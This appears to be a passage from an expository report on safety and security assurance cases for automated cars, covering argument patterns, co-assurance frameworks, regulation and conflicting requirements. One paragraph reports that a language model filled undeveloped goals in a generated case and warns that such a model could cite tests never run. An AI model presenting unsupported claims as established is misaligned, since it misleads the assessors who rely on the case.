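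Two of their decisions would cause trouble in the automated car. First, if a system is safe when switched off, their diagram omits attacks that only switch it off. The car is not always safe when it stops, so its makers would have to include these attacks. Second, they put the statement that an attacker has no physical access to the fault detector in a context node, where it needs no evidence. It should have to be supported, for example by showing that the substation door is locked.

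### Patterns for several concerns

The basic pattern does not specify where the security claims should go in relation to the safety claims. In *Safe & Sec Case Patterns*, Taguchi, Souma and Nishihara (2015) based their answers on how organisations arrange the work. They surveyed research and standards, identified the recurring processes for handling safety and security, and turned each process into an argument pattern.

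Warg and Skoglund (2019), of the Swedish research institute RISE, summarise the existing patterns in *Argument Patterns for Multi-Concern Assurance of Connected Automated Driving Systems*. Some patterns combine safety and security, some keep them entirely separate, and others deal with the dependencies between them in various ways. Warg and Skoglund adopted the pattern in which the safety and security processes refer to each other.

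If an argument starts from processes, a company can recognise its own way of working in it. But the argument easily ends up showing only that people followed the process, and a team can follow every step and still choose a control that does not stop the attack.

Warg and Skoglund guard against this with a pattern that repeats at every level of the design. For each requirement, the pattern requires a claim that engineers have refined it correctly into more detailed requirements and a claim that they have verified it. The lowest level needs only the verification claim, because its requirements are not refined further. They tried their patterns on a satellite positioning unit for a motorway autopilot. One safety goal was that automated driving may start only on roads certified for it. An attacker who falsifies the position could defeat this goal, so the argument links the safety goal to a security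 goal that protects the position data.

They acknowledge that such links multiply as concerns are added. Safety, security and availability can combine in four ways (three pairs and one group of three), and five concerns can combine in 26 ways.

A group around Mälardalen University in Sweden worked on a narrower problem, reused designs. Engineers often take over a known solution, such as a vote between redundant computers, and assume that it will work as well as it did elsewhere. Sljivo, Juez Uriagereka and colleagues, in *Guiding Assurance of Architectural Design Patterns for Critical Applications*, attach a contract to each design, which lists what must be true for it to work and what it then guarantees. Their argument pattern asks the engineers to show five things:

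1. The design suits the problem.
2. Its side effects are acceptable.
3. Its assumptions hold in this system.
4. Its guarantees meet the system's requirements.
5. The engineers have implemented it correctly.

The same pattern works for both safety and security designs. Suppose the automated car had two planning computers, and the brakes acted when both agreed. The contract would require that the two not go wrong for the same reason. If both computers receive their obstacle data over one network, an intruder can mislead both, and the third claim fails. A safety engineer who had checked only for separate power supplies might have accepted that claim.

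The group's software generates this argument from the stored description of the design. However, the contracts are ordinary text, so the software can write a claim that no one has established, and engineers still have to check by hand whether the assumptions hold.

### A coffee cup and a malicious person

In *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities* (2023), Bandur, Lawford and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada examined a finished safety argument to find where malicious acts would break it. The work followed from a 2018 assurance case, published by researchers at the same centre, that gave safety and security equal rank in software updates sent to cars by radio. That case helped them find a vulnerability in an implementation of Uptane, a framework for securing such updates. But they came to doubt the equal ranking, because they were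 worried that a malicious act can bypass the protections a safety argument relies on. They wondered whether they could protect safety without a general security analysis.

One example is a fast-food coffee cup, chosen because it contains no software. The top claim is that the cup is safe in its intended environment and uses, meaning that it does not harm people. Beneath it are claims about the cup's requirements, design, manufacture and storage. A standard question is asked at each step of the argument: how could the cup still be unsafe if all the claims so far were true? The storage claim was added because something might damage or alter the cup before use.

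The team went through the argument level by level and marked every assumption and claim that a malicious person could defeat. At the top level, they marked the assumption that the cup contains no toxic material, which had limited the original argument to burns. In the storage branch, they marked all four claims. The safety argument had relied throughout on people doing the right thing.

**Adding claims.** For storage before delivery, the safety argument had three claims. The team added three about security, so that the parent claim needed all six. This conjunctive addition is the simplest of their patterns, but they describe its drawbacks as serious. Safety and security are argued separately, the branches duplicate each other, and people are less likely to notice how safety and security interact.

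They then compared the wording and saw that the safety claims were about cups and the security claims were about packages of cups. Once they rewrote all the claims in terms of packages, four joint claims could replace the six.

| Subject | Safety claim | Added security claim | Joint claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage conditions | Moisture, pressure and toxic substances cannot harm the stored cups. | The company restricts and monitors access; the packages have protection against tampering. | Packages are in a restricted, monitored area where these things cannot harm the cups by accident or malice. |
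| Instructions | Each package shows storage instructions. | (none) | Nobody can remove or alter the instructions without leaving a visible trace. |
| Checks | Somebody checks the storage every week and records it. | (none) | At least two people check every week for damage and tampering, and sign a record that nobody can change. |
| People | (none) | The company vets everyone with access. | The company vets everyone with access and repeats this periodically. |

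The second and third rows are the best argument for rewriting claims instead of adding new ones. When the team added claims, they left the instructions and the weekly check unchanged, although an intruder could replace the instructions and a dishonest checker could invent the record. They dealt with both problems when they had to write a single claim that would hold against both accidents and malice. The figures for how often and how many people are placeholders for a proper analysis.

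The same step would help the automated car. Its safety argument might include the claim that electrical noise cannot corrupt the lidar's messages unnoticed, with a checksum as the control. A conjunctive addition would be a second claim, that intruders cannot forge the messages, with authentication as the control. A joint claim would be that the planning software acts only on messages that arrive as the lidar sent them. Authentication codes detect random corruption as well as forgery, so one control might support the whole claim. But a joint claim is harder to support, since a test under electrical noise covers only half of it.

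Bandur and colleagues add two patterns for the lower levels of any such argument. The first supports each claim with evidence about the product, evidence that the process used to examine it was suitable, and evidence that the people who did the examination were competent. The second is for claims that something is complete. For example, an argument claiming that a competent team has found all the hazards must also include a claim about the effort to confirm this, such as that independent experts searched for more hazards and found none.

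The completeness goal in the attack pattern needs this kind of evidence. Its value depends on how differently the independent experts work. If both teams apply STRIDE to the same diagram of the car's electronics, they are likely to miss the same attacks.

The method has limits, some of which the team states. It is not a full security analysis, and it does not apply to parts of the argument that only describe a safety process, such as a hazard analysis that excludes malice. Because it starts from the safety argument, it can only find ways to defeat claims that are already there. The car's safety case makes no claim about where a passenger is, so no marked claim would lead the makers to consider the violent former partner. The team says that its techniques apply as well to cyber threats, but it works through only the cup example and had yet to compare the method with the approach that gives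 safety and security equal rank.

### Security cases built from assets

A separate security case often starts from assets, the things whose loss could cause damage, because ISO/SAE 21434 organises its threat analysis around them. In the thesis *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, Mazen Mohamad examined what companies want from such a case before proposing a way to build one.

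At a workshop in a large car company, three groups of four employees with different jobs described 13 ways they would use a security case, and ten of the company's security experts ranked the most valuable. The top five were proving compliance to authorities, assessing a product and planning further security work, defending the company in court, holding suppliers to their contracts, and deciding whether a project is ready for production. Interviews with people in the relevant jobs followed. Companies said they needed, among other things, a common format for exchanging cases with suppliers and a way to include a supplier's confidential argument without seeing all of it.

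Research had not met these needs. Mohamad and his co-authors searched the literature and narrowed 8,440 results to 51 relevant studies. Few involved industry, and in most, the same people proposed the method, built the example and checked it. The studies described many ways to argue but hardly any way to judge whether the finished argument was good.

Mohamad and his colleagues therefore developed CASCADE, which builds a security case in layers. For the car it would run roughly as follows:

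1. The makers list the assets, including the obstacle data.
2. For each asset they claim that a property holds, here that the obstacle data keeps its integrity.
3. They name the threat scenarios that would violate this, such as an intruder forging the data, and the paths by which an attacker could carry them out.
4. For each path they decide whether to reduce the risk, accept it or transfer it to someone else, and they write the resulting requirements as claims.
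5. They attach the evidence.

The makers add two kinds of quality claim to these layers. They claim that each strategy covers everything relevant, which is close to McMaster's completeness pattern, and that the evidence gives enough confidence wherever it appears. Claims that apply to all of a company's products, such as those about its security policy, go in a shared part of the case so that nobody has to argue them again for each car.

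The fourth step can conflict with the third. CASCADE has the makers claim that an attack path cannot succeed, but a decision to accept the risk is not evidence for that claim. To keep the case honest, makers who accept the risk would have to weaken the claim above that decision.

The evaluation of CASCADE is encouraging but limited. Mohamad's team built an example around a headlamp from the standard, and a cybersecurity expert at Volvo Trucks, who had commented on the method during its development, found that it fitted the company's way of working. Two researchers matched the standard's requirements to parts of the method, agreeing on 71% before they settled their differences. A later study at a medical device company identified 17 uses for security cases at the company, which suggests demand but doesn't test whether the cases are sound.

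Evidence was the hardest part in practice. In seven focus group sessions at six companies, staff said that individual teams manage security evidence, without a framework for the whole organisation. Companies already produce many suitable documents but do not treat them as evidence, and the main obstacles were organisational rather than technical. A pattern can show where the makers need a test report, but someone still has to know that the report exists and which version of the product it covers.

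### Filled in is not the same as true

Patterns save work and make gaps visible. If a car's makers have no control against someone altering its stored speed limits, the pattern still requires a goal for that threat, and the hollow diamond beneath the goal shows that the argument is missing. In free prose, they could leave the threat out without anyone noticing.

Like GSN itself, a pattern cannot make the claims filled into it true. Suppose the penetration test in the car's argument examined last year's software, and an update has since changed how the car checks messages. The diagram looks the same and every goal still has evidence, but the test no longer supports its goal. The pattern may make this harder to spot, because people tend to trust a familiar and complete structure.

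Language models have made this distinction more important because they can fill in placeholders quickly and fluently. Odu and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have since overtaken. They translated published patterns into formal rules, gave the models these rules with various kinds of background information, and compared the results with the cases that engineers had written from the same patterns. The eight set-ups with background information produced 320 cases for four systems. The table gives each model's best median score for exact agreement with the engineers' case, where 1 is a perfect match.

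| System | Type of case | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, drone collision avoidance | Security | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| BlueROV2, underwater vehicle | Safety | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Infusion pump | Safety | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Instant messaging server | Security | 0.28 | 0.14 |

Without the patterns and other background, the best median was 0.05. A worked example and information about the system both helped. The two security cases were at opposite ends of the table, so the subject matter is unlikely to be the main difficulty. Odu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the patterns themselves, especially labels that allow "one or more" copies of a node. For the underwater vehicle, the engineers' case had 24 elements, while in one set-up GPT-4o produced 42 and GPT-4 Turbo 18.

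GPT-4o reached 42 partly by writing arguments for two goals that the engineers had left undeveloped. In an attack argument this would be a serious error, because an undeveloped goal marks an attack that nobody has yet shown how to stop. The scores also measure only resemblance to another document, so a model could match the engineers' text perfectly while citing a test that nobody had run on the current system.

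Newer models would probably score higher, but they would still need a good threat list and real evidence, and automation helps less reliably with those. Mohamad's team trained a text classifier to pick out security requirements from 15 sets of specifications containing 3,880 requirements. On documents outside its training data, it found 77% of the security requirements on average, but in the UN regulation on automated lane keeping it found half. A team that relied on it alone would have a poor basis for claiming completeness.

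*LLMs as Judges* (2025) is about language models that review GSN arguments, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) covers defeaters, which are arguments that could undermine an assurance case. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) applies generation to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. An automatic reviewer might well notice that a control goal has no evidence or that two goals contradict each other. But an assessor has to ask the testers whether the penetration test took place and whether they were as skilled as the attacker in the context node.

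## Should safety and security share one case or have two linked cases?

Once engineers have completed an argument about attacks, they have to decide where it belongs and who keeps it up to date. The automated car's makers could put it inside the safety case, so that one argument covers both accidents and attacks. Or the security team could write a separate security case, and the safety case could rely on particular claims from it. Both designs can contain the same claims but differ in who writes, reviews and changes them.

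### Two cases joined by a contract

GSN has an extension for arguments with several owners. A module is a self-contained part of an argument, and its author decides which of its goals other modules may use. An away goal repeats one of those goals in another module and names the module that supports it. A contract records which goal in one module supports which goal in another, and on what conditions. Each team can then rewrite its own module as long as the contract still holds.

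The safety team's claim that the car stops when it should depends on sound obstacle data. The team could add the away goal "The planning software rejects forged or altered obstacle data" and leave the security team to support it with message authentication and a penetration test. If the two teams then wrote a contract, the first draft might look like this (the details are invented).

| Condition | What the safety case needs | What the security case offers |
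|---|---|---|
| Content | Obstacle data arrives as the lidar sent it. | The planning software rejects forged or altered data. |
| Age | The data is at most 0.1 seconds old. | Nothing |
| Attacker | Anybody who cannot enter the depot | An outsider with basic security knowledge, standard tools and public information |
| Software | The version now on the road | The version that the testers attacked last year |

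Only the first row matches. An intruder can delay genuine messages by half a second without altering them. Every authentication code is then still valid, but at 50 km/h the car travels 7 metres on old data. The away goal alone would have hidden this gap, because its wording sounds like what the safety team wanted.

Modules also make circular arguments easier to miss. Suppose the security team claims that intruders cannot change the settings that keep the car's programs in separate partitions. To support this, it cites the safety team's claim that the partitions keep the entertainment program, where an intruder might get in, away from those settings. The safety team supports that claim by saying that nobody has changed the settings. The loop appears only when the two teams' diagrams are combined, so only somebody who reads both will find it.

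### What a single case makes easier

In a single case, the same people see how safety and security interact. Johnson and Kelly write that when the two disciplines work apart, engineers discover conflicts between them late in development, when changes cost more. A single case also avoids repeating arguments, as the McMaster team found when it merged six claims about stored coffee cups into four. And it makes it less likely that both teams will miss an issue, such as the sticker on the stop sign, because each assumes the other has covered it.

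Splitting up the documents can make them harder to assess, even without an attacker. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, an international panel of aviation regulators reviewed the US certification of the aircraft's flight controls. It found that extensive and fragmented documentation had made it difficult to judge whether Boeing had fully shown compliance.

The notation allows a single case to cover both safety and security. The Safety-Critical Systems Club intends its general guidance on assurance cases to apply to any property or combination of properties. In healthcare, ISO's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2025) sets out an assurance case framework for both safety and security, which manufacturers and hospitals can use to tell each other about risks.

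A single case does not have to give safety and security equal rank, and the McMaster researchers had doubts about ranking them equally. The car's makers could keep safety as the only top claim and include security wherever an attack could make the car unsafe. They would still need a separate document to argue that payment details are protected from theft.

### What separate cases make easier

Separate cases let specialists do the work they understand. Johnson and Kelly observe that safety teams are often large and well established, while security teams are small and short of qualified people. A joint method that puts everybody in one room for weeks may therefore be impractical. Johnson and Kelly also doubt that a specialist in one discipline can judge effects in the other, because people who know little about a subject tend to be overconfident about it.

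Safety and security also differ in how they decide that a risk is acceptable. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly, 2020) compares safety and security standards and identifies four characteristics on which the two are most likely to conflict.

| Characteristic | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Risk acceptance | Cautious, with prescriptive requirements | Strategic, weighing risk against benefit |
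| Rigour | Easier to achieve for the whole system, because engineers define its environment tightly | Easier to achieve for single components, under stated assumptions |
| Time | An approved case normally stays valid until a major change | New vulnerabilities force frequent changes |
| Complexity | More components are no problem in themselves | More components give attackers more options |

The last row applies directly to the car. A second planning computer of a different make strengthens the argument about hardware failure but gives the security team another product to examine and keep patched.

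The strongest practical reason for separation is probably that safety and security change at different rates. If a carmaker releases a security patch every month and a major new driving function once a year, a single case needs review thirteen times a year. With linked cases, the security team revises its module after each patch, and the safety team checks only that the contract between the two cases still holds. This saves work only if the contract is precise. If the contract requires only that the car be secure, nobody can tell whether a patch has broken it.

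Confidentiality is another reason to keep the cases separate, because details in a safety case can help an attacker. Safety engineers value openness, but security engineers can legitimately protect a system by hiding information. With modules, the security team can publish the claim "the planning software rejects forged data" and keep the test report private. But a safety assessor then has to trust the claim without seeing the evidence, unless someone with permission to read both cases can vouch for the link.

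### The Safety-Security Assurance Framework

Johnson and Kelly's Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF) takes a middle course that they call independent co-assurance. Safety and security engineers keep their own methods, standards and schedules, but exchange specified information at synchronisation points. They use these exchanges to build an integrated assurance case.

Some industries already use such points. Johnson and colleagues mention standards for aircraft and medical devices that require the two disciplines to communicate, but regard these as the minimum. SSAF lets each project decide how many points it needs and which method to use at each. The makers of the automated car might choose four.

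| Synchronisation point | The safety team provides | The security team provides |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Hazards, safety goals and safe states | Attackers in scope and the threats they pose |
| Architecture | A list of parts that must not fail together | A list of networks and software that those parts share |
| Before release | The data that braking needs, and how recent it must be | Test results and the attacker that the testers imitated |
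| In service | Near misses and unexplained stops | New vulnerabilities and planned patches |

The safety and security teams have to share information with each other because a vulnerability can contribute to a hazard, and a safe stop can be useful to an attacker. The security team can allow for misuse of a stopping rule only if the safety team tells it about the rule.

SSAF has two models. The technical risk model traces causes between security and safety, for instance from a missing authentication check to a failure to stop. The socio-technical model deals with confidence in that tracing. A team can link the right vulnerability to the right hazard and still misjudge the risk because the analyst was inexperienced.

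Johnson and colleagues divide the factors that affect confidence into two kinds. Primary factors, such as an analyst's competence or the suitability of a tool, directly affect the technical argument. Secondary factors, such as a deadline for exchanging information, influence the primary ones. The framework turns both kinds into claims that need support, such as the claim that somebody has the responsibility and authority to manage the interactions between safety and security.

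Johnson and colleagues expect companies to create a new role, much like a systems integrator, to manage the joint argument and its documents and see that the necessary exchanges take place. Without such a role, they write, goals that belong to neither discipline will be overlooked. In the car company, this person would decide which team examines the sticker and find loops that run through both cases. Someone without the power to delay a release could record a mismatch in the contract but not get it fixed.

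### A Bayesian network between two standards

Johnson and colleagues demonstrated the technical model on two widely used standards. IEC 61508 is a general standard for functional safety that industries including carmaking have adapted. Common Criteria is a standard for evaluating the security of computing products. They took 27 requirements for software architecture from IEC 61508 and 21 functional requirements from Common Criteria, then followed the framework's five steps:

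1. They looked for common ground between the two sets and agreed on general categories.
2. They sorted the safety requirements into these categories.
3. They sorted the security requirements separately.
4. They refined the categories together into seven types and linked the safety and security requirements that fell into the same type.
5. They built the links into a model that estimates the effect on safety when somebody reports a broken security requirement.

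For example, the group for resource use and timing links six safety requirements, such as a guaranteed maximum response time and a fixed allocation of resources, to four security requirements, such as reliable time stamps and priority of service. Neither standard links these requirements, so the links are the team's own judgement. To make that judgement open to review, the team used grounded theory, a method from the social sciences in which researchers build categories from data and document each step.

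The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node has a probability that depends on the nodes linked to it. A user enters which classes of security requirement are broken, and the network gives the probability of each of three states, in which the system has violated its safety requirements on resources and timing, on behaviour during failures, or on communication. In a fourth state, no safety requirement is violated. A separate diagram shows which violation leads to which state and what must be fixed to leave it.

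As a small example with invented figures, suppose two security requirements affect timing in the car. Broken time stamps alone would violate the timing requirements with probability 0.6, and broken resource allocation alone with probability 0.5. Other causes violate them 1% of the time. If the causes act independently, the timing requirements are met only when none of them has an effect.

| Report from the security team | Probability that timing is violated |
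|---|---|
| Nothing broken | 0.01 |
| Time stamps broken | 1 − 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.604 |
| Time stamps and resource allocation broken | 1 − 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.802 |

A safety engineer who sees the figure rise from 1% to 60% knows that the planning software may be combining readings from different moments, and can order the cars to slow down until the security team has repaired the fault. The engineer can do this without knowing how the intruder tampered with the time stamps. Johnson and colleagues therefore think the model would be most useful in service, when security problems can arise quickly.

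They also describe several limits. The state diagram assumes that engineers can always find a timely way back to the safe state, which they think is unlikely to hold in every case. The network has no sense of time, so it treats a fault that lasts a second like one that lasts a week. The four states do not show several violations at once, and adding them would make the diagram larger. The three groups alone have eight combinations, and the seven types of requirement have 128.

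This network has two more limits that matter for the car. It carries effects only from security to safety, although Johnson and colleagues describe SSAF as able to carry them in both directions. It also reports a problem only when a security requirement is broken. The sticker breaks no time stamp, password or access rule, so the network would probably keep showing no violations while the car drives through the junction.

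The trial shows that experts can link two standards and use the links, but not that another group would draw the same links or that a project using them would find more problems. Johnson's later thesis develops SSAF into an argument about the risks of interaction, supported by a second argument about confidence in the first. The thesis reports only a partial evaluation through case studies, which found "some utility" in the approach.

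### The 2025 guidance

In March 2025 the Safety-Critical Systems Club's working group on security-informed safety published *Security Informed Safety*, which gives guidance on structuring a joint argument. It uses SSAF to develop a "co-assurance case", and it extends the technical principles in a code of practice on cyber security and safety from the IET, a British professional body for engineers. That code grew out of discussions between the IET's separate networks for functional safety and cyber security.

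Vankeirsbilck's 2025 slides, *Co-assuring Security and Safety during software Development*, list the code's 15 shared principles. Three of them are that the board is accountable for both safety and security, that the organisation should define how it governs the interaction between them, and that its culture should be open while still keeping appropriate information confidential. A company could satisfy all of these with either one shared case or two linked cases. Unlike the code, the 2025 guidance provides a way to turn such principles into claims.

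According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* page, the 2025 guidance covers how to align safety and security activities during a project so that they inform each other. The group was still developing separate guidance on evaluating risk where the two meet, including risks that emerge in service and trade-offs between safety and security. It had put a third project, on matching the two fields' terminology, on hold. The 2025 guidance therefore helps engineers organise a joint argument, but gives them less help with deciding when the risk is acceptable.

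### How vehicle approval pushes the choice

In much of the world, an authority has to approve a new vehicle type before the maker can sell it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers cyber security separately, with an approval for the vehicle and requirements for the company's cyber security management system. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the British authority audits the management system and interviews staff. In the European Union, the regulation has applied to new types of mass-produced cars since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024.

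Authorities also share the cybersecurity file separately. According to guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks the UN's vehicle rules, an authority should upload the cybersecurity information at least 14 days before it grants a first approval. Other authorities then have 14 days to comment. A company that combined everything in one case would have to extract the security part for this exchange.

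The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules specifically for automated driving on 24 June 2026, after the UN working party on automated vehicles approved the drafts in January. The texts are UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, describes two votes on identical requirements. Countries that belong to a 1958 agreement, which recognise each other's approvals, held one vote. The United States, Canada and China voted in the other, under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition. The working party's secretary told AFP that he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

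The new rules put a safety case at the centre of approval. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says that manufacturers must submit claims, arguments and evidence that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. They also need a safety management system, which authorities audit. In a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules depend more on these elements and on monitoring cars in service than on pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft sets no single performance threshold. An earlier European Union act on fully automated vehicles also called for documentation from manufacturers showing freedom from unreasonable safety risks.

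A maker that sells in a country applying both regulations needs a cybersecurity approval and a safety case. The sensible way to connect them is to put an away goal in the safety case and support it with the security team's work.

A security case built on ISO/SAE 21434, such as the one that CASCADE produces, would give the safety case more specific claims to use than the vehicle's cybersecurity approval would. The makers could cite the approval as evidence for the goal that attacks on the driving system are under control. It shows that an authority was satisfied with the company's processes and with the vehicle under that regulation, but the safety team could not learn from it how old the obstacle data may be or which attacker the testers imitated.

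Regulators have begun to connect the two regimes, mainly through reporting. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal on reporting cybersecurity problems in automated cars. Manufacturers would report any identified threat to a safety-relevant control unit, whereas the earlier wording covered only compromised units. Reports would have to align with Regulation No. 155 where it applies. The wider wording would reveal problems sooner, but it still covers only threats to control units, which a sticker on a road sign does not directly threaten.

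In October 2026 the Netherlands suggested an AI management system to complement the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This would divide the work further, because each audited system is likely to have its own staff and files. The person who owns the joint argument would then have more contracts to maintain.

American carmakers have more freedom to choose because the United States has no type approval for cars. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, is preparing voluntary guidance, for which GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters. One is on the safety case, and none has cybersecurity in its title. NHTSA has published its cybersecurity advice separately, so a maker that followed the guidance chapter by chapter could also end up with two unlinked documents.

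The UN rules may also change who writes the safety case. In October 2026 British officials discussed approving an automated driving system as a separate unit, which a supplier could sell to several carmakers. The supplier would avoid repeated assessments, but the officials foresaw that the requirements would be hard to split, suppliers would withhold information and legal responsibility would be unclear. For the invented car, the security evidence behind the away goal might then belong to another company. The purchase agreement, as well as the GSN contract, would have to give the car's makers the right to see that evidence, or at least to have an independent assessor see it.

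## What happens when safety and security requirements conflict?

A contract between the safety case and the security case works when the security team can supply what the safety team needs. But sometimes the two teams want the same part of the car to do opposite things. For example, the security team wants an automated car's doors to stay locked against strangers, while the safety team wants them to open for rescuers after a crash. Someone then has to decide what the lock does, because no wording in the contract can satisfy both teams.

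### Four ways in which safety and security interact

Li and Hankin (2015), in *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS*, list four relations between safety and security requirements, which they credit to Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou's *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP (Boolean logic Driven Markov Processes)* (2010). An earlier paper co-written by Piètre-Cambacédès, *Disentangling the relations between safety and security* (2009), describes relations ranging from reinforcement to strong antagonism.

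| Relation | Meaning | Example in the automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency | Safety depends on a security requirement, or the reverse. | The car stops for obstacles only if intruders cannot forge the obstacle data. |
| Mutual reinforcement | A measure for one also helps the other. | An authentication code reveals both forged and accidentally corrupted messages. |
| Antagonism | Requirements or measures conflict. | The doors must keep strangers out and let rescuers in. |
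| Independence | Neither affects the other. | Encrypting payment details does not change how fast the brakes wear. |

Engineers who use fault trees and attack trees can easily miss antagonism between safety and security. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) give the example of a house door in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*. Locking the door may trap people in a fire, but leaving it unlocked lets a burglar walk in. Standard trees cannot express a condition that causes one harm when true and another when false, because they have AND and OR gates but no NOT gate. None of the 14 modelling methods in their survey introduced a new construct for interactions between safety and security or a new way to measure them.

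The relation analysts choose also affects their results. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) applies the four relations to bowtie diagrams, which link an event's causes to its consequences, and reports that results differ dramatically when the same events interact in different ways.

Research has concentrated on conflicts between safety and security. *From antagonisms to synergies*, a systematic review, found few studies of measures that help both, and far more work on how security affects safety than on the reverse.

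### A lock that must also open

The British Standards Institution discusses conflicts between safety and security in an annex to its code of practice PAS 11281, *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018). Its example is an access system that stays locked when it fails. The system is fail-secure because attackers cannot get in, but not fail-safe because people inside cannot escape a fire. Karanikas (2018) mentions the locked cockpit door as a conflict in aviation. The door keeps hijackers away from the pilots but can also keep out crew who need to reach them.

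Software can find some of these conflicts. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* does so for a building's emergency door, where one requirement unlocks the door when there is a fire and another locks it when somebody has not identified themselves. The method first looks for requirements that set the same signal, here the state of the lock. A logic solver then checks whether they can set it to opposite values, and finds that they do when there is a fire and nobody has identified themselves. Locking the door only when there is neither identification nor a fire resolves the conflict.

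The makers of the automated car could use a crash instead of a fire as the condition for unlocking the doors. The two requirements would then no longer contradict each other, and the solver would report no conflict. But anybody who could fake a crash signal could open the doors. Kolb and colleagues describe the equivalent attack on a building, in which an intruder sets off a fire alarm to release a safety lock. The security team would therefore have to protect the crash signal as it would a key.

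### Eight bytes and a deadline

Many control messages in a car travel over a CAN bus, a shared network whose classic form carries at most 8 bytes of data per frame. BSI concludes that digitally signing every frame is not feasible. The car also cannot sign control messages in batches, because the brakes must receive each one promptly.

A typical modern signature is 64 bytes long, so it would fill eight more frames. At 500 kilobits per second a full frame takes roughly a quarter of a millisecond. If every device sends one message every 10 milliseconds, the bus can carry about 40 unsigned messages or four signed ones in that time.

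A message authentication code, computed with a shared secret key, can be much shorter, but a shorter code is easier to guess. An intruder who guesses a 2-byte code succeeds once in 65,536 attempts on average, which takes about 11 minutes at 100 attempts a second. With a 4-byte code, the average rises to about 16 months, but the code takes up half the frame. The receiver could reject all messages from a sender after many wrong codes, but then an intruder could send wrong codes to block the real brake controller's messages.

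*Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* suggests that messages carrying authentication codes no longer need a separate checksum, because the codes also detect random corruption. This is true of long codes, but a 2-byte code misses about one random corruption in 65,536, while a well-chosen checksum of the same length catches every short burst of noise. The makers should therefore check that their code is long enough before they remove the checksum.

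BSI thinks that dividing the network into trusted and untrusted parts is probably the best solution, although it is hard to add to an existing vehicle. The division is rarely complete because, for example, the entertainment system needs the car's speed to adjust the volume of the music. BSI therefore suggests a one-way gateway that sends the speed to the entertainment system but blocks commands from it. Newer networks with longer frames also ease the conflict over space, but each code still takes time to compute and check.

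### Patching quickly or reviewing carefully

A connected car needs frequent patches because it contains so much software. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (Li, Liu and Li, 2025) cites estimates of more than 100 million lines of code per vehicle and 2 to 5 defects per thousand lines. At 100 million lines, that is 200,000 to 500,000 defects, although only some of them would help an attacker.

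Their study models how delaying a patch exposes a car to more attack attempts. It assumes that the rate of attempts grows over time according to a power law. If the rate grows in proportion to time, the total number of attempts grows with the square of time, so a car patched after 60 days instead of 30 faces four times as many attempts before the patch arrives.

Li and colleagues also question the habit of multiplying the probabilities of a hardware failure and a successful attack. They link the two with a copula, a function that builds a joint probability from separate ones and a measure of how strongly they go together. If the hardware failure has a probability of 1% and the attack 2%, the probability of both is 0.02% when they are independent. When they are as closely linked as possible, it is 1%, or fifty times higher. Li and colleagues prove that the joint probability rises with the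 strength of the link and that a prompt patch lowers it. Their numerical results come from simulations and show how the risk responds to a delay under the model's assumptions. A carmaker cannot use them to decide how many days are acceptable.

A security patch can also make a system less safe. Li and Hankin describe a hypothetical pipeline whose pump and valve must both switch off when a sensor gives an abnormal reading. An attacker jams the connections that the normal shutdown needs, and a back-up reaction takes over. Then a security patch accidentally blocks the back-up. The patch may have fixed a real weakness, but nobody checked what else used the connection it blocked.

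Li and Hankin detect conflicts between safety and security by giving each state of the system two scores. The safety score is the number of safe conditions that the state meets minus the number of unsafe ones, and the security score is calculated the same way. A change that raises one score and lowers the other is a conflict. The method is simple enough to run on every patch, but it gives every condition the same weight, so a blocked emergency shutdown counts no more than a minor departure from the rules.

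BSI advises balancing the risk of waiting against the risk of changing the system, and keeping enough people available to update the safety case so that patches are not delayed. If a weakness is in a remote service, the car's makers could also switch that service off at once and keep the cars running without it while they review the patch.

### An intruder in a moving car

BSI notes that an attacker who wants to override a safety function over the in-vehicle network has to send messages much faster than usual, so the attack is fairly easy to detect. Responding safely is harder. The car could suppress the abnormal messages and let the genuine ones through. If it cannot tell them apart, it has to alert the driver or the other devices without disabling a vehicle that may be travelling at speed.

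The automated car has no driver to alert. If its software filters messages too strictly, it may discard a genuine brake command. If the car cuts off the affected part of its network, it may lose the lidar, and if it stops immediately, it may stop in a junction. An intruder who knows which response the makers chose can trigger it by sending a burst of messages.

The makers therefore have to prepare a response before they finalize the design. They could connect the brakes, the steering and one obstacle sensor through a separate network, so that the car can slow down and pull over while ignoring everything else. BSI recommends identifying at the design stage what incident management will need. The separate network is a good example, because a software update cannot add the wiring later.

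### When the cautious reaction is what the attacker wants

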